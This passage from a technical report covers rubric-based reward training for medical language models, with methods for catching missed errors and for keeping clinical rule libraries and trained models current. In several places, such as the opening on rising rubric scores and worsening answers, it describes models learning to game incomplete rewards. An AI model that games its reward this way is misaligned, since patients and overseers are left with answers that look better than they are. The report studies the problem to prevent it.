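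The evidence that gaps caused the decline is also only correlational. The researchers didn't retrain the model with the missing penalties added, and they trained only once in each setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding up the points is a separate cause of similar damage. No physicians compared the answers, although all three frontier models independently rated the trained model lower overall. The study is good evidence that answers can get worse while the rubric score rises, even with a strong judge, but it is less informative about how much of the loss comes from missing criteria.

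### Adding criteria for known errors

The most direct remedy is to write the missing criteria. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a penalty criterion and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. It detected 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needless urgency and 62% of wrong treatments, but only 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of omissions, even with a description of the error to look for.

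On most of these criteria, the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers. The exception was failing to ask for information, which it flagged in about 45%, so that criterion would be useless as a penalty.

The high score for invented evidence is misleading. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and the judge labeled 29 of them fabricated. It also mislabeled 8 of 10 older real studies. Training on this criterion would probably teach a model to stop citing research. A developer who adds a penalty should test it on true statements that resemble the error.

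A system can also add criteria during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors. This could catch faults that nobody predicted, but it would also add rules to the library that no expert had approved. Logging the proposed criteria for review between training runs would be safer.

### Checking each claim

Another remedy is to check every claim in an answer, whether or not a rule mentions it. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the rubrics. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a Google search and assessed whether the results supported the claim.

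It identified the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors, all of which the rubrics had missed. For wrong doses, it caught about 83%.

The check also flagged the corresponding claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those claims, so some may have been wrong, but a reward that penalised over half of them would be too noisy to use. Searching a trusted medical collection instead of the open web would probably help.

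The other obstacle is the number of searches required. Each answer contained about 32 claims. With 16 answers per prompt and the 12,500 medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used, one pass through the data would take about 6.4 million searches. For now, claim checks are better suited to a sample of answers. Experts can then review the flagged claims and write rules for the errors they confirm.

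Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, use a cheaper check without searches. A judge decides whether each sentence is correct and whether it is necessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both, and recall is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The reward combines them, and if both count equally, it is

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 8 of an answer's 10 sentences are correct and necessary (80% precision), and the answer meets 70% of the rubric by weight (70% recall). Its reward is 0.75. If the model adds 10 more sentences and only 2 are useful, recall might rise to 80%, but precision falls to 50% and the reward drops to 0.62. With the usual reward, the longer answer would have scored higher.

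GPT-5.4, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the model trained with this reward to the original 68.0% of the time on medical prompts from RubricHub, compared with 10.6% for the model given ordinary rubric training. On HealthBench, the figures were 74.1% and 22.1%. The model trained with this reward met about as many criteria as before, with much shorter answers.

The method can penalise useful sentences when the rule library is incomplete, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric's author forgot an important warning, an answer that includes it loses precision, so training would discourage the warning. Developers should still check every sentence for correctness, but be careful about penalising sentences just because no rule covers them.

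### Holding criteria back

Expert criteria kept out of the reward can reveal damage that the training score doesn't show, as they did with the drop in appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. If the criteria already exist, holding them out takes relatively little work, but the model can't learn from them. Developers who repeatedly use them to choose between versions of the model will gradually fit it to them.

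The judge for these criteria should come from a different model family than the training judge. When a judge from another family failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed it about a quarter of the time before training and nearly half the time after.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the gap between their scores. This is a good way to find criteria that the training judge credits wrongly. But if both judges use the same kind of rubric, the gap won't show what the rubric leaves out, so separate criteria are still needed.

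Held-out criteria can also miss errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* holds out HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general and barely beat chance at detecting wrong doses and thresholds in Farrow and colleagues' test. They can reveal that a model buries its emergency advice, but probably not that it has begun to get doses wrong. A developer should also add held-out criteria for the most dangerous specific errors.

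### Abstaining where no rule applies

When no rule applies to a prompt, the system can leave the answer unscored. Giving every answer the same score has the same effect in GRPO, but wastes the compute used to generate the answers. The system can instead use a general rubric, but this may reward length more than accuracy.

The model gets no training on unscored prompts, which are likely to include rare diseases and unusual combinations of conditions. The developer should log these prompts because they show where the library most needs rules.

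Abstaining when no rule applies doesn't catch errors that the rules fail to cover. In the invented cancer library, a rule applies to the answer with the dangerous paracetamol dose, but no rule checks the dose, so the system gives the answer full marks. To find gaps like this, the system could also log every claim that no rule has checked. It shouldn't deduct points for these claims, or the model may learn to say only what the library contains.

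### Testing a library with inserted errors

Any developer with a working scoring system can adapt the method of Farrow and colleagues. They spent $119 on model fees for the 2,700 LiveMedBench pairs, so expert time is likely to be the main expense. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the kinds of error that matter in the field. The 13 medical types are a good start, and incident reports and the library's own failure conditions will suggest others. Have experts mark the most dangerous.
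2. Collect a few hundred answers from the model that is about to be trained. Answers from another model may give misleading results, since Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics caught errors less often in longer answers. Have experts correct any serious faults that are already there.
3. Have two models decide which errors would fit each answer, and continue only where they agree.
4. Have another model insert one error per copy without seeing the rules, so that it can't aim for or avoid them. Set limits on the edit. Farrow and colleagues let a dosage error replace no more than six tokens, which is enough to change "two tablets" to "four tablets" wherever the dose appears.
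5. Check the edits. A program can compare the two versions, and a judge can look for sentences that still give the original fact. Experts should then review a sample of every error type to confirm that the errors matter.
6. Score the original and altered answers separately with the whole system, including the step that selects the rules. Score some originals twice, and include some harmless rewordings, to measure how much scores change by chance.
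7. For each error type, count how often the original scored higher, tied or scored lower. Aim for at least 100 pairs of each dangerous type. If the system catches 20 out of 100, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 13% to 29%.
8. Check that the criterion that changed actually concerns the error. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on research papers with inserted logical errors, warns that a criticism can be related to the altered claim without identifying what is wrong with it.
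9. Find the cause of each miss. If no rule covers the error, write one. If a rule exists but the system didn't select it, fix the retrieval. If the judge had the right rule and still passed the answer, reword the criterion or give it to a checker.
10. Repeat the test with new errors on new answers. Reusing the old ones would show only that the library now catches the errors its authors have already seen.

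## Keeping rules and trained models up to date

A rule library that passes a test with inserted errors today can contain hundreds of outdated rules a year later. Rules become outdated in four ways, some of which are much easier to notice than others.

Rules most visibly go out of date when their source is revised. Huang and colleagues, whose extended matching questions appeared earlier, give an example from thyroid cancer. Doctors used to order a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine for certain tumours that surgeons couldn't remove. The latest guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres, puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first.

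A publisher may also withdraw a source, or a journal may retract a paper, without replacing it. The maintainer should then suspend the rule until someone has checked whether another source supports it.

The evidence behind a source can change before the source is updated. *Updated recommendations* reports a median of 7.2 years between versions of nine partly revised NICE guidelines. If a trial had shown a recommendation to be wrong two years after the first version, the published text could have stayed wrong for another five years. The first versions date from 2003 to 2006, so NICE may update guidelines faster now.

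Finally, a rule can stop working because someone changes a code, unit or shared definition that it depends on. The rule's medical content is still correct, so comparing the rule with its source won't reveal the fault.

### How quickly recommendations age

A common estimate, repeated in *Up-to-dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, is that 20% of recommendations become outdated within three years. At a constant rate, the share still current after one year would be

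0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.928

so about 7.2% would go out of date each year. A library of 5,000 rules would have about 360 stale ones after one year, 690 after two and 1,000 after three. Even one year's loss would affect many prompts, because several rules apply to each. If a prompt uses eight rules and the stale ones are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is stale is 1 − 0.928⁸, or about 45%.

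The estimate comes from only 113 recommendations in four Spanish guidelines. A recommendation counted as outdated if new research could justify revising it, which is a low bar. New evidence reversed the direction of only one of the 25 outdated recommendations. So most of the 360 outdated rules would probably need a change of strength, scope or evidence grade, and few would give the opposite of the right advice.

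Whole guidelines become outdated faster than single recommendations, since a few outdated recommendations can be enough to require a revision. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a review of 17 US guidelines, which estimated that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. If 7.2% of single recommendations became outdated each year, half would last more than nine years.

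The newest figures are for COVID-19 guidance, which changed much faster. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 NICE recommendations between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. The median was 335 days for drug recommendations and 775 days for other treatments, such as breathing support. NICE updated or withdrew a quarter of all the recommendations within 332 days. At that rate, a library of 5,000 rules would have 1,250 outdated rules after 11 months.

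Few fields change as quickly as COVID-19 did, and the count includes small edits such as a corrected link. But the rate of change can vary widely even within one specialty. According to Huang and colleagues, NCCN issues one to three versions of its guideline on the main type of liver cancer each year, and four to six of its guideline on the main type of lung cancer. They had experts recheck MedGUIDE, a set of medical questions from 2025. The answers still matched the latest guideline for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions. Maintainers should therefore set a separate checking schedule for each source.

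### Half the rules in a year

Companies that built expert systems in the 1980s also had trouble keeping their rules up to date. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure its computer systems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language for its successor.

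XCON's rules changed because Digital's products did, so their turnover doesn't show how often medical rules will change, but XCON's maintenance problems are more relevant. Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. A medical library could do the same by giving each specialty its own maintainers.

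AT&T, the telephone company, had a related problem with copies. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) explains that staff had reworked the official product information from engineering drawings into ordering guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date. Some products changed almost as fast as Digital's. AT&T's solution was a single knowledge base that sales staff, engineers and customer service all used. A language model trained on a rule library is another copy of the rules, and it can't be corrected by editing a line.

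### Alerts that stopped silently

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, and the hospital didn't notice for more than three years.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why the number of reminders fell slowly after the drug's code changed. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but their first reminder wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year. The number fell as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to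 appear during a demonstration. The researchers estimated that 9,774 reminders were missing by then, though one patient could account for several.

Some of the same researchers later collected 68 faults from 14 US sites. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, attributes ten of them to new codes or terms that nobody had added to the rules, and six to changed values or units. In one case, a system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds. A rule that still divided by 2.2 would treat a 70 kg adult as weighing 32 kg. Users reported more than half of the 68 faults, but they were much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one.

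Automatic updates can cause faults too. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert for smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit. The alert's drug list included varenicline in any form. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes entered the drug database, the system added it to the list, and smokers who used the spray no longer triggered the alert.

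A missing rule would be even harder to notice during training. If a new code stops a rule from matching, its criterion disappears from the rubrics, and no doctor is there to notice. The average reward may rise if the model often failed that criterion.

Developers can catch sudden failures by counting how often each rule applies. In one of the 68 cases, automatic monitoring detected that an alert had fallen from over 1,000 a day to none. To catch gradual failures like the amiodarone one, developers also need a few test patients for each rule who should trigger it and a few who shouldn't. These patients must take their codes from the current drug dictionary, because a stored patient with code 40 would have passed the test throughout that failure.

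### Why a trained model is harder to correct

Correcting a record in the library takes minutes, and the system can use the new version for the next prompt. A model trained on the old rule has no single record to correct, because training spread the rule's effect over many weights that also affect its other answers. Deleting the old examples from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. Training on new examples makes the new answer more likely, but the old one may return when someone words the question differently. The model's training data probably also included the old advice in textbooks, papers and websites that nobody will revise.

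Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested how well models track changing advice. They collected 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, an open archive, and used language models to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 guideline histories. Where they had the full text of every version, one model extracted differences between the latest version and each earlier one, and another model checked them. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

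GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated one 25.3% of the time. All the models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy fell gradually, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training text because more people have cited them. A developer therefore can't assume a model knows all the guidance published before its cutoff.

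The models' accuracy on questions about recommendations in earlier versions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. They still gave the old advice in answer to some questions about current guidance, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the advice was gone from their weights. They seem to have trouble connecting advice with its date.

In another test that supports this, the researchers asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models never did. The test is strict because each case requires 54 answers, but the results are still poor. Anyone who uses a model to review a treatment decision from 2018 should give it the 2018 guideline.

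### Training on the difference

Huang and colleagues tried to correct a model by training it on contrasts. They took recommendations from current NCCN guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they had it give an alternative and explain the clinical difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the recommendation, the alternative and the difference to write questions about patients. Experts reviewed a 10% sample in each round of writing, and 94.8% of the items in the final check passed.

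The alternative didn't have to come from an earlier guideline, so the method corrects whatever the model gets wrong, including outdated knowledge and things it never learned.

The earlier comparison of question types used this material. Huang and colleagues also compared the best question type with retrieval and with model editing, which tries to change particular facts without changing anything else. The table's last column shows scores on HealthBench Professional, the set of conversations with clinicians. These scores test whether the model kept its general medical ability.

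| Method | Correct cancer stage (%) | Correct stage and rationale (%) | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Training on contrasts | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

On cancer stages, RECIPE almost matched training, but it more than halved the score for general medical ability. A developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed this drop. Training on contrasts also helped with larger and smaller versions of Qwen3 and with a Llama model.

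Accuracy also rose where guidance changes often, from 54.5% to 62.4% on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions. On most of the other cases, it rose from 62.6% to 68.9%. But only about 50 of the 1,992 cases would have had a different answer under an earlier staging rule. Accuracy on these rose from 56% to 62%, a gain of three cases. The study is good evidence that contrasts can teach current guidance, but it provides little evidence about whether they remove the old guidance.

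Test questions with outdated answers can make a successful update look like a failure. On MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions, most of which have outdated answers, the trained model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but on lung cancer cases with current answers, it rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

A high score on an outdated test can also mean that a model gives outdated answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the MedGUIDE lung cancer questions, but only 43.8% of the answers are still current, so it must have given the outdated answer to at least 41% of the questions. Some questions may not have offered the current answer as an option, but the score doesn't show that the model is up to date.

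### A maintenance procedure

Suppose NICE lowered the age limit in its pancreatic cancer rule from 60 to 55. The maintainers of a library and the developers of models trained on it would need to do the following:

1. Watch the sources. Look for new versions, withdrawals, retractions, drug safety notices, and changes to codes and units. NICE's COVID-19 team searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month, but slower topics need less.
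2. Compare the versions. A program can list the passages that differ, and a model can separate changes in meaning from changes in wording. An expert then confirms the changes. Here, only the age is different.
3. Mark the old record as superseded. Give it an end date and link it to the new record, but don't delete it, because someone may need to judge a decision made while it was in force.
4. Run both versions of the rule on every stored case and list those with different results. These will be people aged 55 to 59 with weight loss and a listed sign.
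5. Trace the old version to the training examples, rubrics and rewards that used it, and then to every model version trained on them.
6. Test those models on new questions whose answer has changed, such as one about a woman of 57 with weight loss and back pain. Add patients of 53 and 62, whose answers should stay the same.
7. Correct or retrain the models that still give the old answer, then repeat the test with different wording.
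8. Update the answers in every test set that used the old rule.

Tracing is possible only if the developer kept the right records during training. For each example or reward, the log should include the prompt, the identifier and version of every rule used, the verdicts, the training run, and the resulting model version. It should also include which model wrote the example, because a model trained on another model's answers can inherit that model's outdated rules.

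Even a complete log of the rules used would miss the case of the 57-year-old woman. She was too young for a scan under the old rule, so her rubric contained no criterion about one, and an answer that recommended a scan may have lost points for suggesting an unnecessary test. Developers can find her case by running both versions of the rule on the stored cases. They still need to test the model, because the log can't show how strongly a rule affected it or whether it had already learned the rule elsewhere.

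How to correct the model depends on how harmful the old advice could be and how many rules have changed. If the old advice could seriously harm someone, the developer should put the new rule in the model's instructions the same day. For a few less urgent changes, fine-tuning on contrasts between the old and new answers is a reasonable first attempt, with unchanged cases mixed in to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. If there are many changes, or the old answer keeps returning, retraining with the current library from the last model version saved before the old rule entered training is cleaner. This removes what the model learned from the old library but not what it learned from its original training text.

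Finding out which rules need rewriting can take far longer than rewriting them. Datla and colleagues estimated 5 to 8 minutes per rule, so rewriting 360 rules a year would take 30 to 48 hours. The Spanish estimate required 43 people and about 1,170 hours for four guidelines, and most of that time went to searching for and sorting research papers. Language models could now do much of the sorting, but experts would still have to decide which findings justify a change.

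### When to look rules up instead

With retrieval at answer time, the system looks up the current rule for each question, so a correction to the library takes effect immediately. Retrieval is most useful when rules change quickly compared with how often the developer retrains. If a developer retrains every six months, and the rules last as long as NICE's COVID-19 drug advice and go out of date at a constant rate, about 31% will be out of date by the next retraining. If only 7.2% go out of date each year, fewer than 4% will be.

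Retrieval doesn't guarantee a current answer, though. Guan and colleagues gave two models ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that let a model search the medical literature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Search system | Current guidance | Earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
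| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved substantially on both kinds of question. The smaller differences may mean little, because GPT-5 without search scored 79.7% here but 70.7% in the main results. Newer models may also use search tools better.

In one failure the researchers examined, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents from the web, and answered incorrectly. They blame conflicts between the documents. A rule library should do better than an open search because it can avoid some of these conflicts by removing superseded records before the model sees them, but neither Guan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested a rule library. The model also has to be good enough to use what it retrieves. Basic retrieval lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score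 on HealthBench Professional by more than a quarter.

Retrieval is better for doses, thresholds and other exact values that change often, for rules that differ between countries, and for questions about past guidance. It also lets users see the source. Training is better for skills that a stored rule can't supply, such as recognising an emergency in a vague description or asking for a missing fact. It is also better for models that must work without access to the library.

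A developer can also train a model to use retrieval well by giving it prompts with invented age limits, as in the earlier test, and rewarding it for following whichever limit is in the prompt. If NICE then lowered the limit to 55, the model would be more likely to apply the new number from the library than the 60 it had learned.
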